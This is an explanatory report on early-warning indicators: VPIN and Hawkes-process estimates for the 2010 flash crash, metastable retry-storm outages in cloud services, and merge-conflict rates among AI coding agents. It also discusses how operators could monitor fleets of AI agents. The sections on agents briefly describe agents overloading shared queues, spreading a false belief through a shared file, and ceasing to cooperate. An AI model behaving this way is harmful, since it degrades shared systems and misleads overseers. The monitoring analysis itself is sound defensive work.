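Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN rose in the days and hours before the crash. By their account, at 11:55 a.m. it passed the level that only 10% of past readings had exceeded, and at 1:08 p.m. it passed the 5% level. By 2:30, two minutes before the fund started selling, it had reached its highest level in the history of the E-mini. They proposed a VPIN-based futures contract that traders could use to monitor and manage the danger.

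Andersen and Bondarenko repeated the calculation with trades from January 2008 to July 2010. They too found that VPIN climbed on 6 May, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had been higher than 0.53 on 26 earlier days, about once a month, and it reached its record only after the crash was over. An alarm set at 0.53 would therefore have gone off on those 26 days as well. Some of them may have been turbulent enough to deserve an alarm, but nobody could have known beforehand to choose 0.53 as the threshold.

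The second step of the calculation causes a deeper problem. All trades within a minute get the same label, so faster trading leaves fewer separate labels in each bucket, and there is less chance that buying and selling cancel out. Andersen and Bondarenko illustrate this with a bucket of 1,000 contracts. In the slowest case it takes six minutes to fill, with 500 contracts of buying and 500 of selling. They then let the same trades happen faster:

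| Speed of trading | Separate minutes in the bucket | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 |
| 2 times | 3 | 0.4 |
| 3 times | 2 | 0 |
| 4 times | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 times | 2 | 0.8 |
| 6 times | 1 | 1 |

The trades and their prices are the same in every row. The general trend is upwards, and the irregular steps come from where the minute boundaries fall. If each minute has equal volume and a coin toss decides its label, the average imbalance is about 0.25 with ten minutes in a bucket, 0.5 with two and 1 with one. VPIN can therefore double because trading has sped up, even if the trading is no more one-sided. Andersen and Bondarenko removed the effect of speed by grouping trades into blocks of equal volume, and the measure then tended to be lower when volatility was higher.

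*Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) introduced a second version, which divides each minute's volume between buying and selling according to the size of the price change. If the price is unchanged, half the volume counts as buying and half as selling. A rise of one standard deviation counts as 84% buying and 16% selling, an imbalance of 0.68, and a rise of two standard deviations gives an imbalance of 0.95. This avoids the all-or-nothing labels, but it builds volatility into the measure. Because volatility persists, such a measure will predict future volatility to some extent.

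Andersen and Bondarenko therefore compared both versions with simpler predictors. They used one predictor at a time to predict the average size of price changes over the next bucket and over the next 50. The table gives each predictor's R² on the data used for fitting.

| Predictor | Next bucket | Next 50 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Original VPIN | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Number of separate minutes per bucket | 0.08 | 0.27 |
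| Trading volume over the past day | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Second version of VPIN | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| VIX, the volatility that option prices imply for the next month | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The second row shows a version of VPIN that leaves out all information about buying and selling and keeps only the speed of trading. It predicted volatility better than the original VPIN did, so the buy and sell labels made the prediction worse. The second version of VPIN did better than volume but had only half the R² of the VIX, which anyone could look up during the day.

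A measure that is weaker than the VIX can still add information to it, but these comparisons of single predictors don't test for that. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification*, tested this using more than five years of trades, with records of whether the buyer or the seller initiated each one. VPIN added nothing once they controlled for recent volatility and the trend in volume. The second version of VPIN also misclassified 8.3% of volume, compared with 2.3% for a standard rule that classifies each trade separately, and its errors grew in volatile markets.

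### The authors' reply

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) rejected these findings in a rejoinder, *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They wrote that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and conclusions they had not drawn, and that independent research supported VPIN. They also argued that isolated higher readings in the past were irrelevant because VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash.

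Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, checked the claim about the 99% level. In their data, an hour before the crash the original version was higher than 95.3% of all readings and the second version was higher than 78.7%. At 2:30 the figures were 98.5% and 94.7%, so neither had reached 99%. Requiring a high reading to last for an hour did not make the day more unusual, because the original version had stayed above its 95.3% level for at least an hour on 39 earlier days.

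Counting high readings as a percentage of all readings, rather than of days, also makes VPIN look more selective than it is. It produces about 50 readings a day, so the top 1% can be spread over many days. In Andersen and Bondarenko's data, the second version reached its 99% level on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year. It reached its 90% level on 16% of days, or about once every six trading days. Easley and colleagues had suggested that a regulator might halt trading at the 90% level.

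The independent research included a large study at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tried 16,000 ways of setting up VPIN on many futures contracts. After readings above the 99% level, volatility was higher than average in 93% of cases. Andersen and Bondarenko tested a simpler measure, using one day's volatility to predict the next day's for the S&P 500. When volatility was in its top 5%, the next day's was above average every time. They covered a single market, perhaps an easier one, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. But above-average volatility is common and much less extreme than a flash crash.

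The evidence from both sides favors VPIN's critics. VPIN was high before the crash, but so were several ordinary measures of market activity. Half an hour before the crash, the VIX divided by its average over the previous month was near its 99th percentile, while the second version of VPIN was near its 80th. Andersen and Bondarenko did not count how often the same VIX signal came before a calm afternoon, so this result doesn't show that the VIX can reliably warn of a crash.

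### Estimating the branching ratio from the timing of price changes

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) estimated the share of price changes that were reactions to earlier price changes rather than to outside causes such as news. This share is the branching ratio n.

A market record does not say what caused each price change, so Filimonov and Sornette inferred it from timing with a Hawkes process. This is a statistical model in which every event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the version used here, the expected number of events per second at time t is

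rate(t) = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The constant μ is the rate of events from outside. The sum covers all earlier events, where tᵢ is the time of each one, and β determines how quickly an event's effect fades.

Suppose that n is 0.8 and β is 0.1. Each price change immediately raises the expected rate by 0.08 per second. About 37% of this increase remains after 10 seconds, and about 5% after 30 seconds. In total, the increase produces an expected 0.8 extra price changes, which equals n. If outside causes produce 0.2 price changes per second, the total rate is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or one per second.

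To estimate n, a computer searches for the values of μ, n and β that make the recorded times most probable. The best fit has n close to 0 if events arrive independently at a steady rate, and a higher n if they come in bursts.

Filimonov and Sornette fitted this model to 24 million changes in the E-mini's price between 1998 and August 2010, separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. They measured the price as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, which does not move when trades merely alternate between the two. Their estimate of n was about 0.3 until 2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002 and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 on. An outside event leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − n) price changes, counting the first, so the average rose from 1.4 at the start of the period to about four at the end. They linked the rise to the spread of automated trading.

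A test of n as a warning compared the flash crash of 6 May with 27 April 2010, when Standard & Poor's downgraded the debt of Greece and Portugal. Prices fell by similar amounts on the two days, and volume jumped by similar multiples. On 27 April n stayed within its normal range, as expected if the news was driving the fall. On 6 May it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95 at 2:45 p.m., which raises the mean cascade size from under 4 to 20. It was already above its 95% level at 2:30 p.m., when the number of trades was still rising no faster than on 27 April.

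This result is more interesting than VPIN's because n distinguished between two days that volume could not, but it is weak evidence of a warning. The peak of 0.95 coincided with the crash, so only the 2:30 reading, 15 minutes before the bottom, counts as advance notice. The exact timing of that reading matters because a window centred on 2:30 would include data from after the fund began to sell.

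False alarms are a bigger problem. If the 95% level is based on ordinary trading, one estimate in 20 exceeds it by definition. With a new estimate every five minutes, there would be about four false alarms per trading day, although some would overlap. Filimonov and Sornette had almost 200,000 estimates from ten-minute windows, but they compared only two days and did not count how often n exceeded the 95% level without a crash.

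The data also gave times only to the nearest second, and at the peak of the crash the price changed 194 times in one second. Filimonov and Sornette gave such events random times within that second. In simulations with a known n, this caused an error of less than 1%. But high-frequency traders react within milliseconds, so during the crash many reactions probably occurred in the same second as their causes, and randomizing the times erases their order.

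### Does the estimate depend on the time scale?

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract but found that n was close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. The results differ because of how long each model allows an event to influence later ones. In Filimonov and Sornette's model, the influence fades exponentially, and events before the start of a window do not count. Hardiman and colleagues used a function that fades much more slowly, so a price change can still trigger others hours or even days later.

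On this view, n appeared to rise from 0.3 to 0.8 because reactions became faster. Suppose that each price change has always triggered one more on average. If 30% of these reactions came within the short measurement window in 1998 and 75% did in 2010, the estimate of n would rise from 0.3 to 0.75 even though the true value stayed at 1. Filimonov and Sornette themselves note that short windows make n too low, because the model treats reactions to earlier events as if they had outside causes.

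Longer windows cause the opposite error, an estimate of n that is too high. Trading is busier at the open and close than at lunchtime, and busier in some weeks than in others. When μ is held constant, the fit counts this extra activity as reactions to earlier events. Filimonov and Sornette showed this in a reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2015). They simulated events that never triggered one another but whose average rate changed from time to time. The fitted n was close to 1, although the true value was 0. A provider outage can similarly make AI agents look coupled when they are responding to a shared cause.

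The simple formula based on the mean and variance of event counts is also sensitive to the counting interval. If counts per minute have a mean of 10 and a variance of 40, it gives n = 0.5. If the same events counted by the hour have a mean of 600 and a variance of 15,000, it gives n = 0.8. The hourly estimate includes slower reactions, but it may also include changes in the background rate.

The dispute matters for any warning based on how far n is from 1. If n is always close to 1, its closeness cannot distinguish a dangerous afternoon from a quiet one. A short-window estimate may still be useful as an index of fast reactions if an operator compares it only with earlier estimates made in the same way. But then the threshold of 1 loses its mathematical meaning, and the operator has to find an alarm level by experience, which is hard with so few flash crashes on record.

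### Later crashes

New crashes are the fairest test, because nobody could have adjusted the measures to fit them. One candidate is 15 October 2014, when US government bond prices swung violently within minutes. Another is the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025, which followed President Trump's threat of new tariffs on China. Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money. Each forced sale lowered prices, which pushed more traders to the limits at which exchanges would close their positions.

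The 2025 crash would be a particularly good test for the branching ratio because it involved both outside news, as on 27 April 2010, and internal amplification, as on 6 May 2010. No published study yet seems to apply VPIN or a Hawkes estimate to it and compare the result with volume and volatility. Kirilenko and colleagues could see every account in the E-mini because it traded on a single exchange. A study of the 2025 crash would be harder because cryptocurrency trading is spread over many exchanges with separate records.

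### What a log of agent actions would need

An operator who wants to make the same estimates for AI agents needs a record about as detailed as the one Kirilenko and colleagues used. Most of the fields in that record have a close equivalent for AI agents.

| Field in the futures record | Equivalent for AI agents | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of buyer and seller | The agent and the person or firm it works for | Separates an agent's reactions to others from its own follow-up actions |
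| Time, and order of trades within each second | Time from one shared clock, and a sequence number | Shows which action came first |
| The order that each trade belongs to | The instruction or plan behind each action | Prevents one decision with 100 steps from counting as 100 events |
| Which side accepted a waiting offer | Which agent started the exchange | Shows the direction of influence |
| Price and quantity | Type and size of the action | Allows a calculation of imbalance |

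The sequence number matters because several agents may act within the same second. If the log does not preserve their order, the operator has to guess it, as Filimonov and Sornette did. Clocks that differ between machines by a few seconds can also make a reaction appear to come before its cause.

VPIN also requires actions that have an opposite, such as buying and selling. Agents that share computing capacity reserve it and release it, so an imbalance has a clear meaning. A long run of reservations with few releases might be worth an alert. Writing a report has no obvious opposite. Where the calculation makes sense, the operator should classify every action separately and use blocks with equal numbers of actions. Grouping actions by the minute would repeat the error that tied VPIN to the speed of trading.

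Agent logs would improve on the market record if they also included each agent's attempted, cancelled and refused actions, which Kirilenko and colleagues could not see. They should also record what each agent had read before it acted. In a market, researchers have to infer from timing whether one trade caused another. A log can show that an agent opened another agent's message ten seconds before changing its plan. This doesn't prove that the message caused the change, but it rules out most of the coincidences that a Hawkes process could misclassify as reactions.

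The operator would also need enough events. Filimonov and Sornette's ten-minute windows usually contained more than 100 price changes, and high-frequency traders can react in a fraction of a second. An agent built on a language model may take two minutes to finish a task and pass it on, so a cascade of five steps lasts about ten minutes, and a window should probably cover at least an hour. The fleet would have to produce nearly two relevant events per minute to reach 100 in that time. The workload may easily double within the same hour, for example when an office opens. The log should therefore record incoming requests from people separately, so that μ can rise with them in the model and the extra activity isn't mistaken for a cascade.

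## What do microservice failures show about overload and feedback?

Large computing services sometimes stay down for hours after engineers have repaired the original fault, because the overload has started to sustain itself. By contrast, the price of the E-mini began to recover after a five-second pause in trading on 6 May 2010. The service failures depend on load, capacity and queue length, which operators already measure, so such services are a good place to look for leading indicators.

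Most large internet services consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. When a customer opens a shopping page, one program may call others for the price, the stock level and the delivery date, and those may call more programs. All the calls that result from one request form its call graph. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) describes a 13-day record from the Chinese company Alibaba, covering over 20 million call graphs and more than 17,000 microservices.

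A coordinator agent with a team of workers is much like the program behind the shopping page. Both split a request into parts, send them out and cannot finish until the answers return. If no answer arrives within a fixed time, called the timeout, a program typically sends the request again. These retries help when a fault is brief, but they can also turn it into a long outage.

### How a retry storm sustains itself

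Nathan Bronson and colleagues named such outages in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its initial cause is gone. The service begins in a vulnerable state, in which it handles its normal load but could not recover from a large enough disturbance. A trigger, such as a burst of requests or the loss of some machines, then overloads it, and a feedback loop, which they call the sustaining effect, keeps it overloaded.

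*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) extended this work with a survey of real outages. Huang and colleagues' slides illustrate metastable failure with a retry storm. A service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Other work on the same machines briefly cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out and clients send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400. Capacity then returns to 1,000, but the load is now 400 requests a second above that, so the overload continues.

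Adding a timeout to the example shows when the failure becomes permanent. Suppose clients wait five seconds and retry once, and the service processes its queue in order, including requests whose senders have given up. At the reduced capacity, the queue grows by 100 requests a second. After 30 seconds it holds 3,000 requests, which take five seconds to process, so later requests time out. Their retries begin at about 35 seconds, and the queue then grows by 800 requests a second.

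If full capacity returns at second 36, about 4,300 requests are waiting. New requests wait 4.3 seconds, which is within the timeout, so the retries soon stop and the queue empties. If capacity returns four seconds later, at second 40, about 7,500 requests are waiting, which take 7.5 seconds to process even at full capacity. Every new request times out and produces a retry, so the queue keeps growing and the outage does not end on its own.

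During such an outage the service works at full speed on requests that nobody is waiting for. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker distinguishes throughput, the amount of work completed, from goodput, the amount of useful work completed. Throughput can look healthy when goodput is zero, just as trading volume did during the flash crash.

Huang and colleagues also derive a safe level of load. If the sustaining effect can multiply the load by at most w, a service always recovers once the trigger has gone, provided that

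normal load < normal capacity ÷ w

With one retry per request, w is 2 and the safe level in the example is 500 requests a second, so the service was vulnerable at 700. With two retries the safe level falls to 333, and with unlimited retries no load is safe. If the sustaining effect also reduces capacity, the safe level is lower still.

Operators often choose to run a service above its safe load because it saves money. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of popular items, answers 90% of requests and lets the service accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

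### What public incident reports reveal

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for temporary triggers, effects that kept a failure going, and typical repairs, such as turning requests away. They identified 21 metastable failures, although some reports had too little detail to be sure. A 22nd case came from inside Twitter, where two of the researchers worked. The 22 cases involved 11 organisations.

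| Feature | Share of the public cases |
|---|---|
| Retries as a sustaining effect | More than 50% |
| Engineers' errors or hidden bugs as a trigger | About 45% |
| More than one trigger | 45% |
| A burst of load as a trigger | About 35% |

These failures made up at most 3.5% of the reports, but they caused at least 4 of the preceding decade's 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) similarly describes metastability as rare in general but surprisingly common in widely reported outages. When reports gave a duration, it was most often in the range of 4 to 10 hours.

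Both shares depend on what companies choose to publish. AWS promises a public summary only for events such as those that affect customers broadly and significantly, so near misses are mostly absent. The survey therefore cannot show how often a vulnerable service survives a trigger, which operators need to know to estimate an alarm's false-alarm rate.

The Twitter case shows that a service can keep getting worse after its load falls, so monitoring load alone can mislead. A test with heavy traffic lengthened the queue of a core service, and the longer queue used more memory. The service then spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic clearing of unused memory, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue further. Operators cut the load in stages. At one point it was more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the queue was more than 50% longer and the share of successful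 requests was still falling. The service recovered only after a restart.

### How sharp is the tipping point?

Huang and colleagues reproduced a retry storm in a database with three copies of its data. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The experiment temporarily cut the processing power of the main copy, with these results:

| Cut in processing power | Duration | Normal requests per second | Outcome |
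|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second and useful answers fell by about 90%. Huang and colleagues show only one run for each setting, so chance may explain part of the difference between the nine-second and ten-second results. Even so, a service that survives one shock may fail under a slightly larger one.

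Testing every combination of load, timeout and shock would take far too long. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at AWS narrow the search. They first use a mathematical model that takes seconds to run, then a simulation that takes minutes, and test the real service only at settings that look dangerous.

In one example, a service can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. A model of the service calculates the most likely next change for every combination of queue length and number of requests waiting to be retried. With about 40 requests in the queue and at least 30 waiting to be retried, the service tends to move towards a state in which both numbers stay high.

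Isaacs and colleagues then simulated ten minutes at 15 requests a second, followed by a return to 5. The service stayed stuck when its queue was limited to 150 requests but recovered when the limit was 35. The timeout probably explains the difference. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so most answers arrive after clients have given up, whereas a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, while clients are still waiting. The service got stuck at a normal load of half its capacity, which many operators would consider comfortable. That load is also well above the safe level of 1.7 requests a second that the formula gives for six attempts, yet the service with the shorter queue recovered. A service running above the safe level can therefore get stuck, but it won't always.

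The model replaces exact timers with averages, and Isaacs and colleagues warn that its numbers become less reliable as retries increase. A test version running on Amazon's infrastructure broadly matched the simulation, but retries made up a 20% higher share of its requests after the surge.

### Parts that are stable alone

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is a symptom of how the parts of a system interact. They give each part a potential, a number that measures how far the part is from its goal. The potential is 0 at the goal, and the part's own actions never increase it.

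The potential of a server that can process 35 requests per time step is the number of queued requests above 35. The potential of the program that sends retries is the number of unanswered requests above an acceptable level. After a shock, each part's potential returns to 0 if the other part behaves well. But the two parts can prevent each other from recovering. Retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server then spends time on retries of requests it has already answered, so the list of unanswered requests does not shrink.

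Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a metastable fault as a cycle of parts in which each part has an action that can raise the next part's potential or stop it from falling. They prove that, under their assumptions, a system without such a cycle cannot have a metastable failure. An engineer can therefore rule out these failures by checking the parts in pairs, which is much easier than testing the whole system. This is useful for groups of agents that have each passed their own tests, although someone must define a potential for every agent.

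A system with such a cycle may still be safe, depending on the order in which its parts act. In the retry example, the server can avoid the failure by answering original requests before retries. It then doesn't need to reject requests, which is the usual remedy.

Their theory also covers failures that do not look like overload. At a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept oscillating. An alarm based only on long waits and low goodput could miss this, so an operator also needs to check whether quantities such as the server count settle after a disturbance.

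### Recent outages

An AWS outage in October 2025 shows both overload and oscillation. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a timing error between automated programs erased the network addresses of a database service that many other AWS services use. The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers repaired it by 2:25 a.m.

By then, a system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost many of its leases, the time-limited records it needs to start new work on a server. It tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. it had renewed every lease, three hours after the original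 fault was fixed.

New machines then came into service before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks alternately failed and passed. In response, AWS's software repeatedly removed working equipment and put it back. This oscillation slowed the health checks, and further automatic removals took more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by switching off automatic removal. The outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, but the original fault was present for less than a fifth of that time.

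Microsoft's Exchange email service failed for almost 18 hours from 12 November 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden software defect combined with maintenance that reduced capacity, extra traffic from Microsoft Teams and the North American peak. Without the defect, those three conditions together would have been within normal limits. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, and more than 80% eventually stopped responding.

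Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) shows the outage in data from internet providers. Within an hour, responses had fallen to about 73% below normal, while connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above normal. So at the worst point, clients made about six times as many attempts per response as usual. Waiting clients immediately overwhelmed servers that came back online.

Infoblox calls this a metastable failure. The AWS case is clearer evidence because AWS reports exactly when the original fault ended. Attempts per response at Exchange also rose after the failure had begun, so the rise confirmed the outage but did not predict it. The Teams traffic had moved about 15 hours earlier, and some capacity was already missing. A measure of spare capacity could have shown both changes, but an operator who did not know about the defect would have thought the remaining margin was enough.

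A measure can also fail because it covers the wrong resource. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses an outage of almost eight hours at the code-hosting service GitHub in August 2026. GitHub's software was supposed to add capacity automatically, but it monitored the main program and not the limits of a helper program beside it. The helper reached its limit first, and the failure spread.

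### Does a deeper call graph make failure more likely?

Retries multiply when programs call one another in a chain. In September 2026 Uber published an example in which each program retries once whenever the next program returns an error. If the program three calls down the chain fails, the first caller makes two attempts, each of those causes two at the next step, and each of those causes two more, so the failing program receives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times its normal load. In general, if retries multiply the load by a factor a at each step, they multiply it by a^d at depth d.

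A retry budget limits retries to a share of normal requests. With a budget of 10%, the load at depth 3 is only 1.1³, or about 1.33, times normal. But the load still grows with depth. A service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second can safely handle about 751 normal requests a second at depth 3, but only 683 at depth 4, which is below the load of 700 in the earlier example. Uber avoids this growth by allowing only the program directly above the error to retry, which keeps the factor at 1.1 at any depth.

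This arithmetic shows how depth can make failure worse, but not how often deep call graphs fail in practice. The Alibaba and Meta records include many details of calls, and Meta's include their depth and width. To measure how often deep graphs fail, researchers would have to match such records with outages and compare deep and shallow graphs under similar load.

The maps would also need to include rare paths. Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity at Scale*, found that the same customer-facing function at Alibaba can produce one dominant call graph and several rarer ones with quite different calls. A map based on an ordinary day may therefore omit the calls that matter in a crisis. Any estimate of coupling based on measurement has the same weakness.

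### Why a falling error rate can be a bad sign

Brooker points out that adding retries lowers the daily error rate but can make a service more fragile. Suppose that 1 attempt in 100 fails at random, that a retry fails independently of the first attempt, and that a service with a capacity of 1,000 receives 700 requests a second. If retries are the only sustaining effect, three policies compare as follows:

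| Retry policy | Daily error rate | Load on an ordinary day | Maximum load | Safe level of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 1% | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |
| One retry per request | 0.01% | 707 | 1,400 | 500 |
| One retry, with a 10% budget | 0.01% | 707 | 770 | 909 |

The last two policies look identical on an ordinary day, but only the one without a budget leaves the service vulnerable. The loop gain from retries is close to zero when requests rarely time out, and much higher once most of them do. A team that judges changes by the daily error rate would see the improvement from 1% to 0.01% and miss the increase in risk.

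Repairs can make matters worse for the same reason. After a 2014 outage of an AWS database, engineers decided to have its servers keep retrying instead of giving up, because they believed that too few retries had hindered recovery. Huang and colleagues note that unlimited retries can strengthen the feedback loop, and that a similar failure occurred in another AWS database about a year later. Engineers at the music service Spotify added detailed error logging after one outage. In the next outage, the logging made every failed request more work to handle.

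### Better candidates for leading indicators

Work amplification is the number of attempts a service receives divided by the number of original requests. Its everyday value is a poor warning because it is 1.01 for both retry policies in the table. The maximum is more informative, and operators can often calculate it in advance from the retry settings along a call chain. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that default retry settings can raise resource use to more than ten times its normal level.

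An operator can estimate how close a service is to the point of no return by comparing amplification with spare capacity. In the example, capacity divided by load is 1,000 ÷ 700, or 1.43. Huang and colleagues show that the service will recover if retries and other sustaining effects have multiplied the load by less than this ratio when the trigger ends. The estimate depends on an accurate figure for capacity. At Exchange, the hidden defect made the real capacity under heavy load much lower than expected.

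Queue age, which is how long the oldest request has been waiting, avoids this problem because it rises both when load increases and when capacity falls. It is most useful as a fraction of the timeout. In the retry storm with a five-second timeout, an alarm set at half the timeout would go off after about 18 seconds, roughly 20 seconds before the failure becomes permanent. That is enough time for software to reject new requests, but not for an engineer to investigate. After its 2025 outage, AWS announced that one of its systems would limit incoming work based on queue size.

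Recovery time after a small test shock can reveal a problem even earlier. If a shock leaves a backlog but causes no retries, then

recovery time = backlog ÷ (capacity − load)

A service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700 clears a backlog of 300 requests in one second. If its capacity has dropped unnoticed to 800, clearing the same backlog takes three seconds. Monitoring load, the simplest baseline, would not show the drop because the load is unchanged, so in this case recovery time adds information.

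But a shock too small to cause timeouts does not test the retry loop. In this example, the recovery time would be the same whether clients retry once or ten times. A larger shock would test the loop but might start the outage the operator wants to prevent, and the database experiment shows how little separates a safe test from an outage. Running the larger test on a copy of the service is safer, but the result is only reliable if the copy is accurate. Microsoft's load tests missed the Exchange defect because the test servers had fewer processor cores than the real ones.

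### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Ordinary retry storms can also affect AI agents, because agents reach their models and tools through the same kinds of services. Isaacs and colleagues list an outage at OpenAI among recent metastable failures. Agents can also overload a service themselves, for example by flooding a shared job queue.

Unlike a microservice, an agent can change its strategy when a request fails. If a coding agent's test job times out, the agent might wait, abandon the test, split the job into five smaller ones or ask three other agents to run it. The first two responses reduce the load and the last two increase it. A limit of one retry per request does not restrict an agent that sends a different request each time, so an operator cannot determine the maximum amplification from the settings. Instead, the operator has to count all the work that results from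 each original task, which requires a log that links every action to that task.

This flexibility also weakens the remedy of answering original requests before retries. A server can recognise an exact repeat, but an agent may reword its request or send it through another agent, making the retry look like a new request.

An even larger difference is that agents' messages carry meaning. A monitor can count the late or missing answers that overload produces, but a false answer that arrives promptly causes no timeout or retry. In the Gradient Institute's experiment, agents searched for a contact list that had never existed because of the content of a file. Queue age and work amplification could have been normal when the agents formed that false belief.

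A group of agents may also be harder to repair. Restarting AWS's server-management system cleared its queues and let it recover. Restarting a group of agents also clears their queues, but if one agent has written a false claim into a shared file, the others can read it again when they resume work.

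## How often do AI agents conflict when they share a workspace?

Published conflict rates for AI coding agents range from about 15% to over 50%, largely because researchers use different denominators. None of these figures measures how often agents conflict in ordinary use. A low rate can mean that agents have stopped working together, as happened in experiments reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

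Most of the evidence comes from software, where clashes leave a record. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program in one shared codebase. Typically, each agent edits its own copy of the code, called a branch, and proposes its edits as a pull request. The version-control program Git then tries to merge the edits into the main version. If two agents changed the same lines in different ways, or one edited a file that the other deleted, Git reports a merge conflict, which a person or agent must resolve.

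### What to divide by

A conflict rate depends on what counts as an opportunity for conflict. Suppose ten agents each propose one change. In six of the 45 pairs of agents, both agents edit the same file. One change conflicts with three others, and there are no other conflicts.

| What counts as an opportunity | Calculation | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair of agents | 3 ÷ 45 | 7% |
| Each pair that edits the same file | 3 ÷ 6 | 50% |
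| Each action (here, a proposed change) | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |

The rate per action shows how much work someone may have to redo. The rate per shared file shows how well agents handle overlap. The rate per pair helps predict what happens as a team grows, but it can stay low even as the work gets harder. At a constant 5%, the average change clashes with 0.45 others on a team of 10 agents and with almost four on a team of 80.

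In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) calculated a conflict rate per action by simulating merges of 107,026 agent-written changes from GitHub into their projects' main versions. They found that 27.67% conflicted. But the sample included only unmerged changes, about 15% of the original collection. If all the others merged without conflict, the rate for the whole collection would be about 4%. The share that ever conflicted is higher, because developers often resolve conflicts before merging and Git keeps no record of them.

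The rate also rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for changes of around two lines to nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines. OpenAI's Codex had a rate of 32% and GitHub's Copilot 15%, but this comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the changes, so it doesn't show that Codex is worse at avoiding conflicts.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, took one pair of simultaneously open changes from each of 747 projects and were able to test 716 pairs. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. In 60 projects that had both kinds of pair, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, found rates of 28.3% and 43.3%. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so it is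 unclear whether mixing products raises the risk of conflict.

Subramanian and colleagues also examined 5,936 pairs of changes that edited the same source file and that developers eventually merged, and found that 21.1% conflicted. This rate is close to the 19.8% for same-product pairs only because the samples differ. Of all simultaneous pairs, 7.38% share any file, and the ten busiest projects supply 91% of the pairs, so that figure mostly describes a few very active projects.

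### What a merge conflict misses, and what it wrongly includes

Of the 167 conflicts in the sample of pairs, 79 involved two changes with no file in common. This can happen when two agents start from different versions of the code. For example, agent A might start from Monday's version and edit a file called billing. Somebody else rewrites billing on Tuesday, and agent B starts from Wednesday's version, which includes the rewrite, and never edits that file. When Git compares both branches with their common ancestor, Monday's version, A's edit conflicts with the rewrite, so Git reports a conflict between A and B.

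Subramanian and colleagues rebuilt 48 of these 79 pairs so that both changes started from the same version, and all 48 merged cleanly. At least 29% of the conflicts in the sample therefore came from out-of-date branches rather than the two agents' edits. The test was inconclusive for the other 31 pairs, mostly because their changes would not apply to the older version.

A merge can also succeed and leave broken code. If one agent changes a function to require an extra input and another adds a call to the old form, Git may combine the changes without reporting a conflict, but the program will not compile. In other cases, the program compiles but does the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because it leaves out both problems. However, the rate can also overstate how often agents conflict with each other.

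*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find clashes between code changes, including those that public tests miss. The researchers wrote 581 changes for 18 real projects, and some combinations passed the public tests but failed hidden safety checks. An agent had to pick the largest safe set of changes and merge them in a workable order. Six models did this exactly right in 8 of 324 runs, and they identified between 35% and 58% of the important relations between changes. The researchers deliberately included many interacting changes, so the results don't show how common such clashes are, but they suggest that an agent acting as reviewer would miss many of them.

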